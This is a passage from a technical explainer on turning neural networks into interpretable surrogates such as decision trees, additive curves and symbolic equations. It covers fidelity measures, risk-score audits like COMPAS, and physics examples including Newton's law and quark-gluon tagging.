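where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 0.1, a rival with $p=0.3$ calls for about 6,000 inputs. A rival with $p=0.45$, which is almost a tie, calls for about 104,000. When there are many rivals, the method adds up their probabilities and drops those that have clearly lost. It generates more inputs until one question wins or the sample reaches a preset cap.

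In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from one random forest at each of three caps on the number of inputs per node. The trees all had the same structure only when the cap was a million. But at all three caps, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs. Trees with different questions can therefore match a model equally well, so high fidelity doesn't show that a tree's questions are the right ones.

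They then used data from 836 people who answered an 88-item questionnaire about depression. With up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. It used at most five questions per person and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters less if the tree will replace the model. If the tree is meant to explain the model, a different sample should give the same explanation.

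Their method controls only the randomness of the generated inputs. They did not test whether retraining the forest on new data would produce a different tree. They also generated inputs by adding random noise to real records, as Burger did with the census data, so even a reproducible tree may partly describe the model's behaviour on impossible inputs.

### When a network can be turned into a small tree efficiently

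All these methods treat the network as a black box. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asked what an extraction algorithm could gain from looking inside. The analysis rests on a definition called *PAC-distillation*, adapted from a standard definition of learning in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives the network $f$, including its weights, and a sample $S$ of $n$ inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$. It has to return a model $g$ from the chosen class, such as small trees, so that

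$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[g(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

for every network in the source class and every distribution. In other words, the fidelity must be at least $1-\varepsilon$, except in an unlucky fraction $\delta$ of samples. In ordinary PAC learning the algorithm sees only the labels of the sample. Distillation can't be harder than that, because anyone who has the network can compute the labels.

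Queries alone are sometimes enough to learn what a network computes. If a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends on only five of them, an algorithm can find those five, and how they combine, with few queries. Finding them from noisy examples is believed to take a number of steps that grows like $100^5$, or ten billion. But learning decision trees remains NP-hard with queries alone, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

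Boix-Adserà proved that extraction can be fast if the network represents the steps of the tree internally in a simple way. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of activations of all the network's units on input $x$. For every path $S$ that starts at the top of the tree, including those that stop partway down, there must be weights $w_S$ of limited size with

$$w_S\cdot\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } x \text{ meets every condition on the path}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

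If a path is "low income and missed payments", some weighted sum of the activations has to equal 1 for applicants with both and 0 for everyone else. This is a form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of their activations.

The algorithm first searches for candidate paths, starting with single conditions. It trains a linear model on the activations to test whether the network represents each path, and extends only those that pass, adding one condition at a time. A network with bounded activations and weights can't represent very many paths, so the list stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the surviving paths into the tree that best matches the network's outputs, comparing whole trees to avoid the weakness of greedy splitting.

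The running time grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the depth of the tree, and polynomially in everything else. This is not a serious limitation for a surrogate, since people can't read a very deep tree. The best known running time for learning such a tree from examples alone grows roughly like $d^r$ for $d$ inputs, and according to *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), whether a faster method is possible was still an open question. That paper also considers targets that are not transparent, such as graph neural networks.

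Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs. For trees of depth 5, the algorithm tested about 539,000 of the roughly 2.5 billion possible paths, or 0.02%. The recovered trees were correct on all inputs in four of five cases and on 97% of inputs in the fifth. When the algorithm kept only the ten best candidates at each level instead of a thousand, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

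These networks had learned small trees because their training data came from small trees. A network trained on medical records probably doesn't compute any small tree exactly, so we can at best look for a tree nearly as faithful to the network as the most faithful tree of that size. Boix-Adserà calls this *agnostic* distillation. It can require far more data, and for some classes of models no finite sample is enough.

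### Training a network so that a small tree fits it

Anyone who controls the training can make it easier to extract a short tree from the network. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced *tree regularization*, which adds a penalty to the training loss to favour networks that a short tree can imitate. The penalty is the average number of questions an input passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's current predictions. If 60% of inputs reach a leaf after one question and 40% after three, the penalty is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

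*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) explains that the tree must always match the network to a fixed standard, because otherwise a network could get a low penalty from a short tree that matched it badly.

One small tree may still be too simple for all inputs. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divided the inputs into regions in advance and used a training penalty to encourage the network to match a separate small tree in each. They reported that on several data sets, including two from healthcare, this produced simpler explanations than other penalties with no loss of accuracy.

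None of this helps an auditor who has to examine a finished network. The resulting tree is also not a purely post-hoc explanation, because favoring small trees during training changed the network it describes.

### Tree methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Much current practice is simpler than TREPAN. In State and colleagues' example for their 2026 tool REASONX, a user trains a network, has it label its own training inputs, and fits a tree of depth 3 to those labels with the scikit-learn library. This takes five lines of code and generates no new inputs. The tree has at most eight leaves, so with plenty of training data its lower nodes may have enough examples without generated ones. For a local explanation, REASONX does generate new inputs at random around the case being explained. Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted their power-grid tree in much the same way.

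Other recent work changes how the tree is fitted. Vidal and Ferry note that greedy tree-building is only a heuristic. Their 2026 survey covers solvers that search for the best tree of a given size and can prove they have found it. An analyst can run such a solver on a network's labels as easily as on true labels. In the loan example, it would find the three-question tree that greedy splitting misses, but these solvers can still be slow on larger problems.

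Soft splits, like those in Frosst and Hinton's trees, are another option. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used them for local surrogates and compared these with linear surrogates and ordinary trees as the network being explained became more complex. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. Ordinary trees also lost fidelity, because each split cuts the inputs at a single value of one feature, while the network's boundaries curve. Trees with soft splits still matched the most complex networks well.

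## How is a network approximated by curves or equations?

A decision tree divides the inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the same output. Many networks compute outputs that change gradually, such as a risk that grows with age. A tree needs many small steps to follow a gradual change, but a curve or equation can describe it directly.

### One curve per feature

An additive surrogate is a constant plus one curve for each feature. In their 2018 work on explaining networks, Tan and colleagues chose the curves by least squares. Over $T$ training inputs, they minimised

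$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f(x^t)-\beta_0-\sum_i g_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2 .$$

If the network is a classifier, $f$ is its logit instead of its probability. A probability can't go above 1, so how much one feature can add to it depends on how much the other features have already added. Logits have no upper limit, which makes them easier to split into separate contributions.

Tan and colleagues built the curves in two ways. One used splines, which are smooth curves made of short cubic pieces. The other used many short trees, each of which looks at a single feature. The fitting program cycles through the features, adding a short tree each time to reduce the remaining error. Both methods need the network to label the training inputs only once.

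Tan and colleagues compared these surrogates with three other ways of drawing a curve for each feature. *Partial dependence* sets the feature to one value in every record, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The gradient method multiplies a feature's value by the rate at which the output changes with it. The third method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and are the basis of SHAP. The last two methods produce values for one record at a time, so Tan and colleagues averaged them over all records with the same value of the feature.

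The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the typical difference (root mean squared error) between each set of curves and the network's scores or logits. The scales differ between data sets, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope signals | Pneumonia | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive surrogate, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
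| Additive surrogate, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Shapley values, averaged | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradients, averaged | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The surrogates matched the network best on all five data sets, by a wide margin on loans and a tiny one on credit. This is partly expected, because only the surrogates were fitted to minimise this error. The averaging also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. On the bike data, it raised their error in predicting the number of rentals from 0.37 to 1.02.

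A surrogate could match a network closely just because both follow the data. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained a network on records of pneumonia patients, with measurements such as respiration rate sorted into a few bands, as doctors often do. They then fitted curves to the network's outputs using the original measurements. The curves had steps at the edges of the bands, which must have come from the network because nothing in the surrogate's inputs marked those edges. In another test, they added 1 to the recorded bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump of the right size in that range.

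One good way to use such curves is to look for possible faults and then test for them in the network itself, as Tan and colleagues did with credit data. Lenders expect some features to push a score in only one direction. Of the 16 curves for such features, 15 went in the expected direction, but the curve for months since the most recent account was opened went the wrong way. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in the network's inputs while holding the others fixed, and the network's prediction moved in the wrong direction for 70% of records.

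### What the curves hide

An additive model can't represent an *interaction*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and the network computes $f=x_1x_2$. The output is 1 only if both flips are 1, so its overall average is 1/4. When $x_1$ is 0 the output is always 0, and when $x_1$ is 1 it averages 1/2. The same is true of $x_2$. Because the flips are independent, the best curve for each one is its average output minus the overall average, which gives

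$$g=\tfrac14+\Big(\tfrac{x_1}2-\tfrac14\Big)+\Big(\tfrac{x_2}2-\tfrac14\Big)=\tfrac{x_1}2+\tfrac{x_2}2-\tfrac14 .$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The mean squared difference is 1/16 and the variance of the network's output is 3/16, so the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variance it accounts for, is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The curves are misleading even with an $R^2$ this high, because they show $x_1$ always adding a half, when it adds 1 or nothing depending on $x_2$.

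If the flips are instead coded as −1 or 1, the same formula $f=x_1x_2$ gives a different function, equal to 1 when the flips match and −1 when they differ. The output averages zero for each value of $x_1$ and for each value of $x_2$, so the best additive fit is the constant zero, with an $R^2$ of 0. Both curves are flat, although the output depends entirely on these two features. A flat curve therefore does not prove that a network ignores a feature.

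The two functions contain the same interaction. The differences in the table equal a quarter of the product of the flips when each flip is coded as −1 or 1. Only in the first function does each flip also have a separate effect, which the curves can capture.

Tan and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network. They added several interactions to an artificial function, including $x_1x_2$ with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve for $x_2$ did not change. Some other interactions changed the curves because averaging did not remove all of their effect. A reader cannot tell from a curve how much of it comes from the feature alone.

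On the bike data, the network's error in predicting rentals was 0.38 and the additive surrogate's was 0.98. Adding a term for each important pair of features cut the surrogate's error to 0.60. One such pair was time of day and whether it was a working day. Demand peaks from 7 to 9 am and from 5 to 7 pm on working days, but between 10 am and 4 pm at weekends. A single curve for time of day has to blend the two patterns.

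People can read a pair's effect as a heat map, but 24 features make 276 pairs, so someone has to choose which to include. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, chose them using a large pretrained model for tables. They found the interactions that most often mattered to its predictions, including some among three features, and added them to an additive model. Over 79 small data sets, this gave better predictions on average than two standard ways of choosing interactions. They wanted a good additive model of the data and did not offer it as an explanation of the pretrained model.

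### Separate curves for separate regions

Another remedy is to split the inputs into regions with a small tree and fit an additive model in each. In the second coin example, one split on $x_1$ is enough. The output equals $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1 and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is −1, so two straight lines match the network perfectly. Greedy tree-building misses interactions of this kind and would not make that split, but a program that fits a line on each side before evaluating the split would find it immediately.

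Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four algorithms for building model-based trees, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. All four fitted a linear model in each leaf. In one simulation, the slope of $x_2$ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes-or-no feature $x_3$ and on whether $x_1$ was above its average, so four regions describe the function exactly. The black box was an XGBoost model, an ensemble of trees, that had learned the function from 1,000 examples.

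| Algorithm | Average number of regions | Fidelity on new data ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 4.0 | 0.987 |
| GUIDE | 4.0 | 0.987 |
| MOB | 14.6 | 0.977 |
| CTree | 13.5 | 0.956 |

SLIM and GUIDE split on $x_1$ and $x_3$, the features that determine which slope applies to $x_2$. MOB and CTree mostly split on $x_2$ itself, so they needed more regions and still matched the black box less well.

Gradual interactions were harder for all four methods. In another simulation, the slope of $x_2$ was $4+3x_3$, so it changed continuously with $x_3$. SLIM reached an $R^2$ of 0.963 with about two regions, but needed about 14 to reach 0.991. Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering an additive model with pairwise terms in such cases. They also found that fitting straight lines leads to unnecessary splits when a feature has a curved effect of its own. In a simulation with several curved effects,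 SLIM with linear models made about 20 regions, and 61% of its splits were on features that took part in no interaction. When it fitted curves in each region instead, it averaged two regions and an $R^2$ of about 0.93.

None of the black boxes was a neural network, and every function was a short formula with at most six features. The results show which algorithms find regions when they exist, but not whether real networks divide into a few regions of this kind.

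### Comparing a risk score with what really happened

Auditors often can't query the model they are investigating. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed an audit that needs only a table of people with their features, the scores that the black box gave them, and what happened to them later. The auditor fits one additive model to the scores, called the *mimic model*, and another to the real outcomes, called the *outcome model*. Both use the same people, the same features and the same kind of curve, so the auditor can subtract one from the other:

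$$d_i(x_i)=s_i(x_i)-o_i(x_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the mimic model's curve for feature $i$ and $o_i$ is the outcome model's. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes support. There is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another, which is a practical reason to use curves. Auditors who fit their own surrogate also don't have to trust one from the company, which could design it to conceal bias.

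The subtraction makes sense only if the scores and outcomes are on the same scale. With one score from the Chicago police, for example, the real risk barely changed below a score of about 350 and then rose steeply. Tan and colleagues corrected this by transforming the scores to rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They also refitted both models on many subsets of the data to get a margin of error for each difference.

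They first tried the method on two scores whose input features were known. The first estimated whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Given 126,457 stops and 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the score was additive and the data included every feature it used.

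The second was the Chicago score, which estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16. Its curves for the eight unused features, which included race and sex, were flat. The outcome model's curves for those features varied, so the features carried information about shootings that the score left out.

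They then audited COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting rearrest that Rudin criticises, using records from Broward County.

| Feature | Mimic model compared with outcome model |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | Much the same over most of the range |
| Age | Low risk at 18 and 19, where outcomes show the highest; also differs above 70 |
| Race | Higher risk for African Americans and lower for white people than outcomes support |
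| Sex | Higher risk for women and lower for men than outcomes support |

The curves don't show what causes these differences. Only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20 and only 0.5% were over 70, so the curves at those ages are based on few cases. Tan and colleagues found that very young age interacts strongly with other features, such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. COMPAS might give low scores at 18 and 19 because it handles these interactions badly. The outcomes may also be biased, since past discrimination affects who gets arrested. A race curve that isn't flat does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model because a score can be biased through other features correlated with race.

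The mimic model was also a poor match for COMPAS. Its typical error was 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither a linear model nor a random forest did better. One possible reason is that COMPAS relied on information missing from the county's records. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects the score and also predicts the outcome, the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model should be positively correlated.

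For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three audited scores, including one from the lender Lending Club, the correlations were zero or very close to it. The amount of data did not seem to be the problem. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data cut its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

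The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but does not help predict the outcome, and when it does detect that a feature is missing, it can't identify which one. A correlation could also arise because both models fail to capture the same interaction among the recorded features. That is less likely for COMPAS, since random forests can represent interactions and did no better. If important features are missing, the differences in the table are less reliable, because the mimic model may attribute to race or sex an effect that comes from information COMPAS used and the auditors did not have.

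### Searching for an equation

*Symbolic distillation* is the search for an equation that reproduces the outputs of a network or one of its parts. Unlike a curve, an equation does not have to be read off a graph. The search method, *symbolic regression*, tries combinations of variables, constants and operations without assuming a particular form.

Symbolic regression programs write each equation as a tree and measure its size by counting the nodes. The equation $3x+a$ has size 5 because it contains two constants, one variable and two operations. PySR, a widely used program, starts with several populations of equations. It repeatedly draws a few equations from a population and usually copies the one with the best balance of size and accuracy. It then alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another equation. From time to time it also tunes the constants,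 simplifies expressions such as $x+x+x$, and moves equations between populations. At the end it lists the most accurate equation found at each size.

Someone then has to choose from the list. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a software package for symbolic distillation, use PySR's rule. (This is Elizabeth Tan. Sarah Tan led the work on additive surrogates.) Each equation's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error since the previous equation on the list, divided by the increase in size:

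$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\log(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{size}_j-\text{size}_{j-1}} .$$

In one example, a network had learned how particles move under a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The equations below describe one output of the part of the network that handles pairs of particles. $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical gaps between two particles, $r$ is the distance between them, $m_2$ is the second particle's mass, and $a$ and $b$ are constants.

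| Size | Equation | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $a\,\Delta x/r^3+b$ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | $a\,m_2\,\Delta x/r^3+b$ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x+\Delta y)/r^3+b$ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | $a\,m_2(\Delta x+0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3+b$ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | $a\,(m_2+0.06)(\Delta x+0.59\,\Delta y)/r^3+b$ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the equation of size 18, and the extra constant at size 20 is clearly not worth adding. This equation contains the inverse-square law, because $\Delta x/r^3$ is the horizontal direction, $\Delta x/r$, times $1/r^2$. But the equation of size 16, which gives the two directions equal weight, came very close to being selected, so it is worth looking at the whole list and not just the selected equation.

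### Why it helps to fit the parts separately

The number of possible equations grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reduced the search by fitting equations to separate parts of a network. Suppose the true relationship applies a function $a$ to a sum of values of another function $b$, and the search has to try $10^9$ candidates to find each function. Searching for both together would mean trying all $10^{18}$ combinations. If a trained network computes $a$ and $b$ in separate parts, a program can record the inputs and outputs of each part and search for the two equations one after the other, trying only $2\times10^9$ candidates in total.

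One approach uses graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a *message*. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives, and a second part turns the total into the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

The messages can be more than an analogy. Let $\phi$ be the second part, set aside the particle's mass, and suppose the network is exactly right. One message $e_1$ must then give the force $F_1$, and two messages must give the sum of two forces:

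$$\phi(e_1+e_2)=F_1+F_2=\phi(e_1)+\phi(e_2).$$

Since $\phi$ is linear, the messages must be linear mixtures of the true force components if a message has as many components as a force and $\phi$ can be inverted. If a message has 100 components, many other solutions are possible.

Cranmer and colleagues tested how well the true forces accounted for the most variable components of the messages. These are the $R^2$ values in two dimensions.

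| Force | 100 components | 2 components | 100 components, with a penalty on large messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $1/r$ | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to $1/r^2$ | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

A network can be accurate without having readable parts. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment, the prediction errors of the unrestricted and two-component networks were within about 5% of each other on three of the four systems. But the search found the right form of the force law for all eight messages in the two-component networks and for only four in the unrestricted ones, and some of those four were incomplete. The search also found the right form for all eight in a new variant that removes the least variable components during training, though a few of the equations had a stray constant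 or a missing term.

Even a correct equation may describe a slightly different quantity from the one a physicist expects. For two of the forces, the equations left out the mass of the particle receiving the message. The first part of the network had apparently learned accelerations instead of forces. This leads to the same predictions, but the second part only has to pass on the sum of the accelerations.

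The best-known result concerns dark matter, where nobody knew the right equation. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a detailed simulation to estimate how concentrated a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. They extracted a new formula from the network, and it predicted data unlike the training data better than the network did. This is a success for astronomers, but it also makes the formula a poor guide to what the network does on such data. The method encourages this difference because, after replacing the network's parts with equations, Cranmer and colleagues refit the constants to the original data. Refitting pulls the equations towards the right answers rather than the network's, as mixing true labels into a surrogate's targets does.

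In a similar case from *SymTorch*, Tan and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and then replaced the network's central part with equations. On new data from the same trajectory, the network's squared error was 8.2 and that of the replacement equations was 15.7. Over 200 trajectories with other starting points, the replacement equations did better than the network. They differed from the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinate system.

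Equations can also compress a network. Tan and colleagues replaced four layers of a small language model with equations, which let it process text 9.8% faster with some loss in quality. They reduced each layer's input to 32 numbers and fitted eight equations per layer. Most of the loss in quality came from this reduction, not from the equations.

They also looked for the formula behind another small language model's arithmetic. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, the selection rule chose $x_0x_1$ plus a small term containing a sine. They take the extra term as a sign of systematic errors in the model. But the plain product was also a candidate, so the extra term depends on the selection rule as well as on the model.

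### Five formulas for one network

Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, searched for a formula to identify whether a quark or a gluon produced a jet of particles. They began with ParticleNet-Lite, a network that takes a jet's individual particles as input and has an AUC of 0.902. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet.) But they fitted the formula to a smaller network, which they trained on seven summary measurements of each jet and which had an AUC of 0.874.

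The formula they chose has size 26 and uses five of the seven measurements:

$$0.89\tanh^3\!\Big(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{p^2(C-0.29)^2}-0.008\,S\,r+\frac{0.56}{n}\Big)+0.061 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of particles, in hundreds, $S$ is the variety of particle types, $r$ measures how energy spreads out from the centre, $p$ measures the extent to which a few particles carry most of the momentum, and $C$ measures how energy is shared between pairs of particles. The formula's AUC was also 0.874. Like the networks, it was less accurate on jets from a different simulator.

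Vent and colleagues ran the search five times at this size and got five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. The second was

$$\Big(0.7-0.29\tanh\!\Big(0.04\,p\,r\big(S+(C-1.36)^9\big)-\frac{0.74}{n}\Big)\Big)^6 .$$

Both formulas contain a term in $1/n$, which fits the physics, since gluon jets tend to have more particles. But in the first formula $p$ is combined only with $C$, while in the second it also multiplies $r$ and $S$. A physicist who saw only one formula could draw the wrong conclusion about which measurements the network combines.

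An equal AUC is also weak evidence that a formula matches a network, because AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the jets. When Vent and colleagues used the number of particles alone, formulas from $0.177/n$ to the longest all had an AUC of 0.839, but the squared difference from the network's output fell from 0.029 for the simplest of these to 0.00004 for the longest. They also found almost no variation in the overall distribution of scores among the five large formulas, but formulas with the same distribution can still disagree about individual jets.

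### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Physicists may hope that a network that predicts nature accurately has found the underlying law, and that symbolic regression will reveal it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary orbits by training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

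They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five random samples of solar systems, using the two masses and the distance as inputs. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which omits distance, and another was $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. When they ran the search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

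Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules that work for particular tasks, not on a single law. The odd formulas are stronger evidence against a single law than for piecemeal rules, because symbolic regression returns its best equation even when no short equation fits well. We can reasonably infer that the predicted forces don't obey Newton's law, but not that the transformer computes the cosine of a cosine. The formulas also describe a model that had been retrained to predict forces, not the one that predicted the orbits.

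The force task may also have been hard because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. Only the comparison model received the masses directly. But a second experiment, which used no equations, supports the same conclusion as the first. Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer on 100 small data sets, each with a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities as its target. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

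Their result doesn't contradict the earlier success with graph networks, which are built to add up pairwise influences. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network trained on orbits, but with Newton's laws of motion built into the network beforehand.

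## How is a surrogate's faithfulness to the network measured?

Researchers measure how well a surrogate, such as a tree, a set of curves or an equation, matches a network by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. They can compare outputs in several ways, and a surrogate that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

### Labels, scores and probabilities

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network choose the same class. It doesn't account for how confident each model is. If a bank uses its network's scores to set interest rates, a surrogate can match every lending decision and still misrepresent the rates.

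Researchers who compare scores mostly use the root mean squared error (RMSE) or $R^2$. For $n$ inputs, with $\bar f$ as the network's average output,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t\big(f(x_t)-g(x_t)\big)^2},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\big(f(x_t)-g(x_t)\big)^2}{\sum_t\big(f(x_t)-\bar f\big)^2}.$$

Other measures compare the full lists of class probabilities. If the network gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the surrogate gives it $q_i$, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

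$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two lists are identical. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* takes the midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$ and averages $D(p\,\|\,m)$ and $D(q\,\|\,m)$.

Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5.

| Applicant | Network | Surrogate | Same decision | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | yes | 0.409 | 0.119 |
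| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | yes | infinite | 0.003 |

The models make the same decision about applicant 1 although their probabilities are far apart, and different decisions about applicant 2 although their probabilities are almost equal. For applicant 3 their probabilities are close, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because the surrogate gives default a probability of zero and the network doesn't. This often happens with decision trees, since a leaf whose training examples all belong to one class usually gives every other class a probability of zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem because it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

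The surrogate's $R^2$ on these three applicants is −0.13. A negative value means that the surrogate does worse than a constant, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note. Here, predicting the network's average output of 0.82 for every applicant would have produced a smaller squared error, because the surrogate is so far off on applicant 1.

RMSE has no such comparison built in, so a reader has to supply one. Shrestha and colleagues measured the RMSE of local surrogates in neighbourhoods of different widths, using 50,000 generated inputs each time. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's linear surrogates had an average error of 0.064 in the narrowest neighbourhood and 0.811 in the widest. The network's outputs were probabilities, so a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have had an error of at most 0.5. A linear surrogate can do worse because its outputs can fall below 0 or above 1. The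 piecewise-linear surrogates that Shrestha and colleagues proposed had errors of 0.008 and 0.203 in the same neighbourhoods.

Even the very small errors may not be impressive, because in a narrow enough neighbourhood the network's output hardly changes and a constant would match it well too. $R^2$ would show this, but where the output is nearly flat, errors too small to matter can make it very low.

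### How often would a constant answer agree?

Label agreement also needs a baseline, especially when one class is much more common than the other. In the diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used, 11.8% of patients had the disease. If a network labels the same share of patients high-risk, a surrogate that labels everyone low-risk has a fidelity of 88.2%, though it contains no information about how the network tells patients apart.

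One can correct for this by asking how much of the remaining disagreement a surrogate removes:

$$\frac{\text{fidelity}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

A fidelity of 95% sounds excellent, but against this baseline it gives (95 − 88.2)/(100 − 88.2), or about 58%.

Bastani and colleagues used the F1 score for problems with two classes, which deals with part of the problem. If "high risk" is the class of interest, F1 is

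$$F_1=\frac{2A}{2A+B},$$

where $A$ is the number of patients whom both models put at high risk and $B$ is the number on whom they disagree. Calling everyone low risk makes $A$ zero, so the score is zero as well. Calling everyone high risk gives 0.21. F1 does not count the patients whom both models put at low risk, however, so the score changes if one switches the class of interest.

### The link with accuracy

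Readers often see only the accuracies of the network and the surrogate, which limit the fidelity without determining it. Let $b$ be the share of inputs on which only the network is right, $c$ the share on which only the surrogate is right, and $e$ the share on which both are wrong but choose different classes. Inputs that both get right add equally to the two accuracies, so

$$\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g)=b-c,\qquad 1-\text{fidelity}=b+c+e.$$

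None of the three shares can be negative, so $|b-c|$ is at most $b+c+e$. The gap between the accuracies is therefore at most one minus the fidelity. But a small gap does not guarantee a high fidelity, because two models can disagree often and still have similar accuracy if each is right about equally often when they disagree.

With only two classes, two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same class, so $e$ is zero, and the two accuracies and the fidelity determine $b$ and $c$. On Craven and Shavlik's voting task, for example, the networks were right 92.2% of the time and the TREPAN trees 90.8%, with a fidelity of 95.9%. So $b-c$ is 1.4 points and $b+c$ is 4.1, which gives $b=2.75$ and $c=1.35$.

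| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 89.45% | 2.75% |
| Network wrong | 1.35% | 6.45% |

The networks were wrong in 7.8% of cases, and the trees made the same mistake in 6.45% of cases, or about 83% of the networks' errors. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding and only 40% for promoters, two of Craven and Shavlik's other tasks. Someone who used the promoter tree to find out why the network makes mistakes would be studying a model that gets most of those cases right. This can't be seen by comparing the accuracies of the tree and the network, which are only three percentage points apart.

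### Agreement on the network's mistakes

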